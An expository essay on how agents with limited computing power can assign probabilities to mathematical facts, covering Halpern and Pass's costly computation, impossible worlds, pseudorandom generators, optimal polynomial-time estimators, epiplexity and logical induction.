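Halpern and Pass's main example raises the prize. An agent receives a number n and wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether it is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. If the agent's favoured answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth

1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 1,000 dollars.

This is more than $1 when p is above 0.5005. Halpern and Pass expect many people to pass on all but simple numbers. At these stakes, passing makes sense only for someone who is almost exactly undecided or unwilling to risk $1,000.

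Suppose a program costs k dollars to run and is right with probability q. Running it beats passing immediately if 2,000q − 1,000 − k > 1, which means q > 0.5005 + k/2,000. For a program that costs $100 to run, the threshold is 0.5505.

The charge for computation can make a program that sometimes passes better than one that is always right. Suppose the agent starts with even odds. A thorough program is always right and costs $500, so it is worth $1,000 − $500 = $500. A quick program costs $50, settles the question with probability 0.6 and otherwise passes, so it is worth 0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $1 − $50 = $550.40, and the agent should choose it.

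The agent may also be unsure how accurate or how fast a program is. The table shows an agent's beliefs about one number n and one deterministic program M.

| State | Is n prime? | Output of M | Charge for time | Net result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | "Prime" | $100 | +$900 | 0.45 |
| 2 | No | "Not prime" | $100 | +$900 | 0.45 |
| 3 | No | "Prime" | $300 | −$1,300 | 0.10 |

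The expected payoff of running M is 0.9 × $900 − 0.1 × $1,300 = $680, so the agent should run it. But arithmetic already determines whether n is prime, what M will print and how long it will take, so at most one row of the table is mathematically possible.

### Impossible worlds

Philosophers call the other rows impossible worlds. On the standard account of knowledge, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka, a person knows a statement if it is true in every world they consider possible. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so this account also assumes logical omniscience. Hintikka in 1975 and Veikko Rantala in 1982 avoided the assumption by letting a person also consider worlds where a mathematical falsehood is true.

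Halpern and Pass need such worlds because a logically omniscient agent would choose the short program that prints the right answer, and the difficulty of the calculation would not affect its choice. Halpern and colleagues also allow states where a program stops after a certain number of steps when in fact it keeps running. The modeller lists what is true in each state without adding every logical consequence, so these states do not lead to the absurd $500 million bet on the googolth digit of π.

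Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares this approach with three others, using the example of Alice, who does not know whether n is prime. If n is prime, a rival approach describes Alice with a single world where n is prime but she is not aware of it. That represents her inability to work out the answer, but it includes no world where n is composite, so she has no alternative to weigh when she bets. With impossible worlds, she can consider both a world where n is prime and one where it is not.

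An impossible world may contain both a statement and its negation, or neither, so the probabilities of the two can add up to more or less than 1. Halpern and Pucella show that if the modeller adds no restrictions, the only constraint on a statement's probability is that it lies between 0 and 1. In the primality model, however, each state labels n either prime or not prime, so those two probabilities add up to 1.

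The modeller still has to decide which impossible worlds to include. In 1999 the economist Barton Lipman used impossible worlds to represent the preferences of someone who may not notice that two descriptions of an outcome are logically equivalent. In his model, the person's preferences determine the impossible worlds. As Halpern and Pucella point out, neither his model nor the earlier philosophical work provides a method for generating the worlds, even in the simple case where the only question is whether one number is prime.

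### Information that saves work

The framework gives a value to information that makes a problem easier to solve. In Halpern and Pass's example, an agent gains $1 million if it learns a secret number between 1 and 1,000. The number is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2^20 (about a million) of the 2^40 possible combinations. The probability of opening the safe is therefore about one in a million, and the attempt is worth about 95 cents.

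If somebody tells the agent the first 20 digits, only 2^20 combinations remain. The agent can try them all, so the hint is worth almost $1 million. The usual calculation of the value of information, which ignores the agent's limited time, gives zero because each possible secret still has a probability of 0.001.

Halpern and Pass define the value of computational information as

E[supₘ E(uₘ | q)] − supₘ E(uₘ),

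where M ranges over the available programs, uₘ is the utility of running M and q is what the agent learns. The first term is the expected utility of choosing the best program after learning q, and the second is that of choosing the best program without it. ("Sup" means the highest value, or the limit of the values if no single program is best.) Unlike Russell and Wefald's value of computation, this measures the worth of being told something before the program runs.

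The safe example can be modelled without impossible worlds, because the owner could have set any combination. Learning which program correctly tests for primes is different, because whether a program is correct is a mathematical fact. Halpern and Pass consider numbers below 2^40, with 10 points for a right answer, 1 point for passing and a deadline of 2^20 steps. If primes and composites are equally likely, they expect the agent's best program to be worth little more than 1 point. A program known to be correct and fast enough is worth 10 points, so being told of one is worth about 9.

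Only about 3.7 percent of the numbers below 2^40 are prime, so if each number is equally likely, a program that always prints "not prime" already does well. Halpern and Pass do not specify the penalty for a wrong answer, but if it is 10 points, this program's expected score is about 9.25, and being told of a correct program adds only about 0.75.

A conversation can likewise be worth much less to an agent with limited computing power. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100, and an informant will reveal the number to anyone who can factor the product of two large primes. The conversation is worth 99 points to an agent with unlimited computing power, and close to nothing to one with too little to factor the product.

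### Costs and limits without uncertain calculations

Halpern and Pass also use the effort of computation to explain habits that psychologists have described as biases, such as giving too much weight to first impressions. Suppose someone has to guess whether a claim is true, starting from even odds, and a correct guess is worth 1. Each report on the claim is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and reading it takes effort worth 0.1.

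Guessing without reading is worth 0.5, and reading one report first is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Reading until two reports agree, up to a maximum of three, raises the probability of a correct guess to 0.784, but it takes 2.42 reports on average, so it is worth only 0.542. The best plan is to read only one report. Halpern and colleagues note that the agent in this kind of example is unsure only about the claim and knows exactly what every program does.

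Other models limit the agent's computing power instead of lowering its utility for using it. In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman modelled players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma as finite automata, machines that have a fixed number of internal states and move between them in response to inputs. He showed that players with this limitation can cooperate in equilibrium.

Andrea Wilson later applied finite automata to a single decision. The agent receives a series of signals about whether the world is good or bad, and has to choose at an unpredictable moment. The best automaton has its states arranged in a line from "good" to "bad". It responds only to the strongest signal for each side, and rarely leaves either end once it gets there. Two such automata can start in adjacent states, receive the same misleading early signals followed by better ones, and finish at opposite ends.

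Halpern and colleagues extended this to a world that occasionally changes. In one test, the world switched between good and bad with probability 0.001 per round. A risky action gained 1 in the good state and lost 1 in the bad state, while a safe action gained nothing. An agent that always knew the state could average only 0.5. A five-state automaton averaged more than 0.4, and a two-state automaton averaged more than 0.15.

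None of these automata has beliefs about calculations. The signals vary at random, some automata make random moves, and the researcher uses ordinary probability to work out how well each design performs. Critch and Krueger's criticism therefore cannot apply to this part of the paper they cite.

### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed another alternative in 1994, which uses no probabilities. In their model, an agent knows a statement if the agent's own algorithm outputs "Yes" when given that statement. The other possible outputs are "No" and "?". The model suits problems in computer security, where an eavesdropper may hold an encrypted message without being able to read it. But an agent can't decide whether to accept a $1,000 bet from the output "?" alone.

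Halpern and Pucella's *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (2005) extends the idea to algorithms that toss coins. One of its examples is Michael Rabin's test for primes, which picks a random number and uses it to check n. If n is prime, the test always answers "Yes". If n is composite, at least half of the possible picks expose it, so the test wrongly answers "Yes" with probability at most 1/2. Ten independent runs on a composite n will all be wrong with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

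These are chances in the strict sense, because the picks are random and another run can come out differently. They do not give the probability that n is prime. If the agent put that probability at 0.01 beforehand, and exactly half of the picks would expose a composite n, one "Yes" raises it only to about 0.02. Halpern and Pucella measure the weight of the test's evidence without assuming any prior probability that n is prime.

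Arithmetic also determines how many picks would expose a particular n, but an agent who knows n may not know that number. Halpern and Pucella therefore add an impossible world for each value the agent considers possible. Their model represents the random picks separately from the unknown facts about n.

### Uncertainty or chance?

Halpern and Pass make the same separation. In a machine game, a program that randomises receives a string of coin tosses as an extra input, while unknown mathematical facts are part of the state of nature. They note that a number is either prime or not, and describe the probabilities of the two states as the player's prior beliefs. Halpern and colleagues likewise write that impossible states represent an agent's "possibly mistaken beliefs".

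The formula for expected utility treats the state like a random event, so the calculation would be the same if state 1 meant "the coin lands heads" instead of "n is prime". We can use the same formula for both without confusing them, just as ordinary decision theory uses one formula for a coin that nobody has tossed yet and a coin that has already landed under a cup.

O(M, s, t) has a single value in each state, so within a state a deterministic program gives the same answer every time the agent runs it. Two runs therefore print a 7 in exactly the same states, and the model correctly prices the double ticket on the millionth digit of π at ten cents. If Critch and Krueger mean that the model treats repeated runs as separate random events, which would be a real error, they are wrong.

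A better objection is that the model does not explain where the agent's probabilities come from. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they assume the agent can assign a probability to, say, a program stopping within 10,000 steps, and that finding this probability takes computation. Russell could at least take his distributions from records of earlier Othello searches. Halpern and Pass suggest that an agent might start with a set of possible probabilities and narrow it over time, but they leave this for future work.

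The model also does not determine how beliefs should change when a calculation is partly finished. A program can respond to its own intermediate results, for example by passing if a test takes too long, and an agent that learns a fact can discard the states where that fact is false. But learning that 7 divides n, where n is larger than 7, should also rule out n being prime. A model with impossible worlds may include a state where 7 divides n and n is prime, and the agent will keep that state unless the modeller has excluded it in advance.

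These gaps can be expensive. An agent facing the $1,000 bet on a number drawn at random from those below 2^40 might give "prime" a probability of 0.5. If no program is worth running, the agent's best choice in the model is to pass and take the dollar. Always answering "not prime" would earn about $925 on average, but nothing in the model makes the agent's 0.5 a mistake.

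## Randomness relative to computing power

Halpern and Pass do not say which probability an agent should give to the result of an unfinished calculation. Cryptographers have studied a case where one choice is clearly best. They design deterministic programs and believe that no fast program can distinguish the output from coin flips. If they are right, a reasoner who can run only fast programs loses almost nothing by betting on the output as if it were a series of coin flips.

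### Pseudorandom generators

John von Neumann joked in 1951 that anyone who uses arithmetic to produce random digits is "in a state of sin". He was right under the strictest definition of randomness, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces to Per Martin-Löf. In 1966, Martin-Löf called an infinite sequence random if it passes every test a computer could carry out, however long the test takes. The digits of π fail because one such test is to compute π and compare the digits.

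Cryptographers consider only efficient tests. An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, such as n² or n³. A pseudorandom generator G is an efficient deterministic program that takes a short random string of k bits, called the seed, and stretches it into a longer string of n bits. A test D is any efficient program that reads n bits and prints 1 or 0. Its advantage against the generator is

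|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|,

where s is a random seed and u is a string of n true coin flips. G counts as a pseudorandom generator if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other inverse power of k as the seed gets longer. The output is then computationally indistinguishable from coin flips. The definition goes back to Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali in 1982. Andrew Yao showed in the same year that it is equivalent to another condition: no efficient program that has read the beginning of the output can guess the next bit with a probability noticeably above 1/2.

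A pseudorandom generator's only random input is its seed. A generator that expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so it can never output nearly all of them. A test that tried every seed could recognise the generator's output almost without error, but at a trillion seeds per second it would take about 10^19 years. The bits look random only to observers who can't do that much computing.

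### Bets as tests

Suppose a reasoner bets on the generator's bits one at a time at even odds. It uses an efficient rule to choose each bet, up to $1 on either value, from the earlier bits. Let W be the reasoner's total winnings in dollars after n bits, so W lies between −n and n.

1. Against true coin flips, every bet is fair, so the expected value of W is zero whatever the rule.
2. The rule can serve as a test. Given a string of n bits, the test simulates the bets, adds up W and prints 1 with probability (W + n)/2n. The test is efficient because the rule is efficient and W is easy to add up.
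3. On coin flips, the test prints 1 with probability 1/2. On the generator's output, it does so with probability 1/2 + E[W]/2n. Its advantage is therefore |E[W]|/2n.
4. If no efficient test has an advantage above ε(k), then |E[W]| is at most 2nε(k). This is negligible because ε(k) is negligible and n is at most a fixed power of k.

If the largest advantage is 2^−60, for example, even the best rule for betting on a million bits wins less than two trillionths of a dollar on average.

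The same argument covers any decision whose payoff the reasoner can compute efficiently. If payoffs lie between −M and M, switching from coin flips to the generator changes the expected payoff of an efficient strategy by at most 2Mε(k). The best efficient strategy for coin flips therefore earns at most 4Mε(k) less against the generator than any other efficient strategy. Finzi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to quicksort, a sorting method that can use random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably slower with pseudorandom bits, timing it would be an efficient test for telling them from random bits, and no such test exists.

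The limit on payoffs matters because even a negligible chance of winning can be valuable if the prize is large enough. A gambler could guess the generator's k-bit seed, compute the n-bit output and bet $1 on that exact string at 2^n to 1. If the string comes from coin flips, the bet is worth roughly nothing on average. If it comes from the generator, the guess has a probability of at least 2^−k of being right, so the bet is worth about 2^(n−k) dollars.

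The argument covers only one output string at a time. A test can easily detect that two runs from the same seed match, so pseudorandomness does not justify pricing a double ticket as if the runs were independent.

### The best probability for a hard question

Many calculations are partly predictable, so 1/2 is not always the right probability. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives the example of a car with the licence plate 7614829. A friend bets that the number is composite and offers 10-to-1 odds. About 6 percent of numbers of this size are prime. Because the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the probability that it is prime rises by a factor of 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 22 percent. A $1 bet on "prime" then has an expected gain of 0.22 × $10 − 0.78 × $1 = $1.42, so it seems sensible to accept. The bet loses, because 7,614,829 = 271 × 28,099, but 22 percent still seems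 a better estimate than 90 percent.

Kosoy's definition makes this precise by considering many questions at once. A problem consists of a set of yes-or-no questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution over questions. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An efficient program P that assigns a number to each question is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other efficient program Q,

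E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where ε(k) is negligible and the averages are over questions of size k.

Squared error favours estimates that match frequencies. Suppose the answer is yes for 20 percent of a group of questions, and no efficient program can tell which ones. A program that always gives 0.2 has an average squared error of 0.16, while one that always gives 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25.

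Kosoy proves that 1/2 is the optimal estimate for a problem based on a one-way function. Such a function is easy to compute, but an efficient program has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces its output. Suppose f₁ is a one-way function that gives a different output for every input. Someone picks two random k-bit strings x and y and reveals f₁(x) and y. The question is whether x has an odd number of 1s in the places where y has a 1. If x is 1011 and y is 0110, y has 1s in the second and third places, where x has 0 and 1, so the answer is yes.

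The reasoner has all the information it needs, because f₁(x) determines x, but no efficient estimator has a noticeably smaller error than the constant 1/2. If one did, a program could answer "yes" with the probability that the estimator gives and be right noticeably more than half the time. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that such a program could be used to reverse the function efficiently.

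The licence plate fits the definition less well. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved in 2002 that a program can determine in polynomial time whether a number is prime, so the best polynomial-time estimate of the probability that a given number is prime is either 0 or 1. The 22 percent is a good estimate for someone who has only a few seconds for mental arithmetic.

Kosoy also partly answers the question of how an agent could find its probabilities. Anyone can make up practice questions for the one-way function, because the person who picks x and y knows the answer. Where this is possible, a program can run every short program on a set of practice questions and use whichever has the lowest squared error. Kosoy proves that this produces an optimal estimator, though the remaining error only has to meet a weaker standard than "negligible". Russell used records of earlier Othello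 searches in a similar way, but did not prove that no efficient program could do better.

Under suitable conditions, optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. If many questions get estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, the proportion whose answer is yes will be close to that range. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ little on average. If a falsehood is hard enough to detect, there can even be a well-defined best estimate of what would follow from it, which would avoid the absurd $500 million bet on the googolth digit of π.

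### Information relative to a computing budget

Classical information theory implies that a deterministic program cannot create information. Claude Shannon's measure, entropy, is roughly the average number of bits in the shortest possible description of an outcome. By this measure, a million pseudorandom bits from a 128-bit seed contain at most 128 bits of information, because the program can reproduce them from the seed. But an observer who can't find the seed has to write down all million bits to record the output.

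Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information for an observer with a time limit T. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data X within that limit, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's probabilities. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", which measures how much structure the observer can learn. The second term is then the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much the observer cannot predict.

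A pseudorandom generator expands k random bits into n bits. The Shannon entropy of its output is at most k, but for a polynomial-time observer the time-bounded entropy is at least n − 2 − nε(k), which is close to n. To this observer, the output looks like almost n random bits. Its epiplexity stays close to a constant, so the observer can learn almost nothing from it.

Other deterministic processes also create structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, starting from random rows. The models soon learned to predict rule 15, which produces regular patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, so its output had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. They kept improving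 on rule 54 with more computation, and its output had both structure and unpredictability.

All three rules are deterministic and have equally short programs, so a reasoner who knows only that a process is deterministic cannot tell how random its output will look. These measurements depend on the kind of model, and an efficient program might still predict rule 30 even though these models failed to, although researchers believe that rule 30 is hard to reverse.

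Unpredictability can also depend on the order in which an observer receives information. Someone who knows two large primes can easily multiply them, but someone who sees the product first may find the primes as hard to predict as random numbers. In classical information theory, the total information is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues prove that it differs for polynomial-time observers if suitable one-way functions exist. An efficient model that predicts such a function correctly in the easy direction therefore cannot also satisfy Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing conditional probabilities.

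A larger computing budget can change both measures. In another experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly learned more patterns as their budget increased. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. They expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

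Knowledge of the process that generates the data matters too. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulated financial crises. A risk model can learn from a deterministic simulator because it receives only the simulated events and has to find the patterns in them. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the data can collapse. The paper describes the useful uncertainty as epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge rather than chance. Critch and Krueger argue that earlier models miss this same distinction.

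### The problem of a single question

The guarantee for a pseudorandom generator is an average over seeds, and Kosoy's is an average over questions, so neither justifies a probability of 0.1 for a 7 in the googolth place of π. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, points out that for a problem with only one question, the best output is the true answer. Of ten tiny programs that each print a different digit, one is correct. Nobody knows which, but the definition of an optimal estimator compares a program with every efficient program, including those that nobody could identify. Kosoy requires estimators to be optimal only as k grows because a program can store any finite number of answers.

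Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes complexity theory as the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. He illustrates the difficulty with finite problems by imagining a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation of up to 10^20 bits. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so in principle a program could use it to converse like a human. The objection to the table is that its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, which makes sense only if one considers conversations of different lengths. Similarly, asking whether digits of π are hard to predict requires considering positions with more and more digits, such as a random position with 100 digits and then one with 200.

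Critics object that a statement about what happens as n grows without limit need not imply anything about the values of n that people care about, such as 10,000. Aaronson accepts the logical point. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient, but in practice it would be much faster than one that takes n^10,000 steps, which counts as efficient. He replies that such cases are rare, and that anyone who rejects the conclusions of the best available theory should explain why. This is a fair defence of using the theory as a guide, but a result about the average over many questions still doesn't guarantee anything about a particular question.

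MacFie proposes judging the method that produces a probability, since people tend to use the same rules of thumb for many questions. A method that assigns probability 0.1 to each possible digit at a remote position of π may be excellent, even though the correct probability for each is either 0 or 1. But someone has to decide which other questions to include in the comparison and how often each comes up. The number on the licence plate, for example, is a seven-digit number, and about 6 percent of those are prime. It is also not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and about 22 percent of the seven-digit numbers with that property are prime. If the friend deliberately looked for composite numbers without small factors, neither figure is right. MacFie regards the choice of comparison questions as a source of subjectivity.

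Judging a method by its worst case avoids the need to choose a distribution, but the resulting estimates are useless. MacFie notes that the best worst-case estimate is always 1/2 unless the program can solve the problem exactly. Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality use versions of pseudorandomness that apply to a fixed infinite sequence of questions or choices, but these also do not determine the probability of a single digit.

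### Unproved conjectures and better-equipped opponents

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Aaronson notes that a proof would settle the most famous open problem in computer science by showing that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions a program can check efficiently. A program can efficiently check whether a seed produces a given string, so if P equalled NP, a program could also find the seed efficiently and use it to recognise the generator's output. Kosoy's proof that 1/2 is optimal also depends on an unproven assumption, that one-way functions exist.

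According to Aaronson, almost all complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP are hard for typical inputs as well as in the worst case. Pseudorandom generators require the slightly stronger assumption that someone can generate hard questions together with their answers. Aaronson replies to complaints about unproved assumptions that they at least make clear what a sceptic has to claim. Someone who thinks a reasoner should not treat a particular generator's output as random must claim that an efficient test can distinguish that output from truly random output.

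The guarantee also depends on the reasoner's computing budget staying within the limit. A computer that checks a trillion seeds per second could try every 40-bit seed in about a second. A reasoner who acquires such a computer should stop treating the output of a generator with 40-bit seeds as random, even though the generator has not changed.

An opponent with more computing power, or with the seed, can also break the guarantee. Suppose a bookmaker knows the seed and sells even-odds bets on the generator's bits, choosing which value to offer each time. The reasoner considers every bet fair and buys them all. The argument that turned a betting rule into a test no longer works, because simulating these bets requires simulating the bookmaker, which the reasoner cannot do without the seed. At $1 a bet, the reasoner will lose $1 million on a million bits, even though the bits would pass every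 efficient test.

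## Probabilities as prices that no efficient trader can exploit: logical induction

Cryptographers call a generator's output pseudorandom if no efficient test can tell it from coin flips. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues set a similar standard for a reasoner's probabilities. They treat the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives "the millionth digit of π is a 7" a probability of 0.1 must be willing to buy or sell that share for ten cents. The probabilities meet the standard if no efficient trading strategy can gain an unlimited amount at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

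The usual rule against Dutch books is much stricter, because a reasoner breaks it by mispricing a single mathematical fact. Under logical induction, a trading program may contain the answers to the first thousand questions about π, and it will make money on them. To keep making money after that, it has to find new answers efficiently. If it can't, its total gain stays bounded and the reasoner has not violated the logical induction criterion.

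### Proofs, prices and traders

A logical inductor works alongside a slow theorem-proving program, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process. Each day the process can add to a finite list of proved statements. In their standard example, the list for day n, Dₙ, contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

The reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement each day. Pₙ(φ) is the price of the statement φ on day n. A single computer program must be able to produce all the prices, with no limit on how long it takes.

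A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A strategy must also respond to prices continuously, because some statements refer to their own price, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". A share in that statement is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would profit at any price. If its strategy were continuous, it would have to pass through a price at which it neither bought nor sold, and there it would gain nothing.

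The theory also needs a way to value shares in statements that nobody has proved or disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proof would be pricing whether a statement is provable. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, so in such a market neither a share in one of them nor a share in its negation would ever pay.

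Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every "world" that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A world labels each statement true or false, obeys the elementary rules for "and", "or" and "not", and labels every statement in Dₙ true. In each world, exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so one share of each is worth $1 in total.

Many of these worlds are impossible worlds, because they contain falsehoods that the deductive process has not yet refuted. The theory includes every world that fits the proofs to date, so the modeller does not have to choose among them, as the modeller does in Halpern and Pass's model, or give them probabilities.

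In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents and sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents. It also sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 98 cents. The trader pays $2.47 overall. Until the deductive process proves that 1 + 1 = 2, there is a possible world in which the trader owes another $4, for a total loss of $6.47. After the proof, the holdings are worth $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader has gained at least 53 cents in every remaining world, even though the conjecture is still open.

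Write Tᵢ for the trades on day i and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the trader's net gain or loss after n days according to the world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ}

has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is a computable series of prices that meets this criterion.

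### Constructing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by describing an algorithm for one. It has four steps:

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a time limit that grows as a fixed power of n. If the program does not produce a valid strategy within its limit, it trades nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list, and trader number k starts trading on day k.
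2. Limit their budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy that cannot lose more than b dollars in any world consistent with the proofs so far. The copy scales down any trade that could exceed the budget.
3. Combine them. The algorithm multiplies the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds up all the results. Even if every copy loses its whole budget, the combined trader loses only $2.
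4. Find prices at which the combined trader gains essentially nothing.

The last step applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a rule for adjusting the prices of the statements that the combined trader may trade that day. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. The new prices vary continuously with the old ones because the strategies are continuous, so the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

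At these prices, the combined trader buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so it cannot gain in any world. The exact prices may be irrational numbers, which a program cannot write down in full. The algorithm therefore searches through sets of fractional prices until it finds one that limits the combined trader's gain on day n to at most 2^(−n) dollars. Its total gain is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1.

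Suppose some efficient trader could exploit these prices. It would be on the list, and one of its copies would have a large enough budget to follow its strategy in full. That copy's gains would grow without limit, and the combined trader receives a fixed fraction of them, so its gains would also grow without limit. But the combined trader gains less than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit these prices.

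The same arithmetic limits how much each copy can gain. Since the others can lose at most $2 between them, trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a $1 budget, the limit is $6,144 for the tenth trader and about 8 × 10^30 dollars for the hundredth. The prices may therefore do badly for a very long time against a trader far down the list.

### Pricing a digit of π

Suppose question n is whether the 10ⁿ-th digit of π is a 7, so the sixth question is about the millionth digit. Each question takes only a few characters to write, but with known methods the work needed to answer it grows at least tenfold from one question to the next. An efficient trader that tried to compute every answer would soon fall behind.

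A simplified market with two traders shows how the price can approach 0.1. If the price is p, trader A buys 3 × (0.1 − p) shares and trader B buys 0.5 − p shares, where a negative number means a sale. Their trades cancel out when p is 0.2. At that price, A sells B 0.3 of a share for 6 cents.

To limit their risk, the traders wait for each answer before they bet on another question. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, B gains 24 cents a tenth of the time and loses 6 cents otherwise, for an average loss of 3 cents per question. A $3 budget lasts B roughly a hundred questions. After that, only A is left in the market, and A stops trading when the price is 0.1.

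The full algorithm has infinitely many traders like B, each betting on a different pattern in the digits. One might bet on 7s only at even-numbered questions. If 7s are more common there, this trader wins money from A, and the price of those questions eventually has to rise. If no such pattern exists, the trader loses its budget and the price returns to about 0.1.

Suppose the deductive process computes a digit and it is a 3. A share in "this digit is a 7" is now worthless in every world consistent with the proofs. If its price stayed above some positive amount, a trader could sell a share every day and gain without risk. The price therefore falls from 0.1 to 0, while prices for questions about later digits stay near 0.1.

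### Results about the prices

*Logical Induction* collects 17 of the many earlier suggestions for what good reasoning about mathematics should look like. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of them, that a computer can carry out the method and that nobody can exploit the reasoner in practice. They prove that versions of ten others follow. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit them.

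**Convergence.** The price of every statement settles down, so the limit

P_∞(φ) = limₙ Pₙ(φ)

exists. If a price kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could buy a share at the low price, sell it at the high one and gain 20 cents each time. The trader must never hold more than one share. A trader that bought ten, then a hundred, then a thousand would take larger and larger risks, and its possible losses would have no limit.

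**Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. P_∞(φ) is 1 if φ is provable and 0 if its negation is provable. If the axioms imply that φ and ψ cannot both be true, then

P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

If the axioms settle neither φ nor its negation, the limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1.

**Learning provable patterns.** A price is of little use if it becomes accurate only after a proof is found. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider sequences of statements φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can generate. If every statement in the sequence is provable, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are.

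Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. The only way to confirm it for a particular input is to run the program, which takes one day for the first input, ten for the second, a hundred for the third and so on. A share in "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" pays $1 once the sentence is proved. If the share's price on day n kept falling to $0.90 or less as n grew, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least ten cents. The price on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, even though the proof arrives around day 10^(n−1).

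Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy receiving many unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In their story, Hardy verifies enough of them to trust later ones that he cannot yet prove.

A similar result covers programs that never stop. If an efficient procedure lists such programs, then for any computable limit on running time, however fast it grows with n, the price of "the nth program stops within the limit" approaches 0 as n grows. Halpern and Pass assumed that an agent had probabilities of this kind. The theorem describes how such probabilities could improve with experience, though it does not give the probability for any particular program.

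**Learning frequencies.** The result that bears most directly on chance concerns sequences with no pattern that a trader could use. To define such a sequence, give each statement φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. An efficient program must produce the weights, which may depend continuously on the prices so far, and they must add up to infinity. Giving weight 1 to even-numbered statements and 0 to the rest is one example. A sequence of statements, each provable or disprovable, is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such choice of weights,

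(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

approaches p, where tᵢ is 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 if it is not. No efficient way of selecting statements then finds a group in which the truth is more or less common than p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p for every pseudorandom sequence that an efficient program can write down.

If the price were repeatedly more than 5 cents below p, for example, a trader could buy only on those occasions. A fraction p of those shares would still pay $1, because selecting statements by their low price is one of the allowed ways of selecting them. The trader would gain more than 5 cents a share on average.

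This definition applies to a single fixed sequence, such as the questions about digit number 10ⁿ, whereas the cryptographic definition requires a random seed and an average over possible questions. Nobody has proved that the digits of π meet the definition, so the price of 0.1 depends on assuming that they do.

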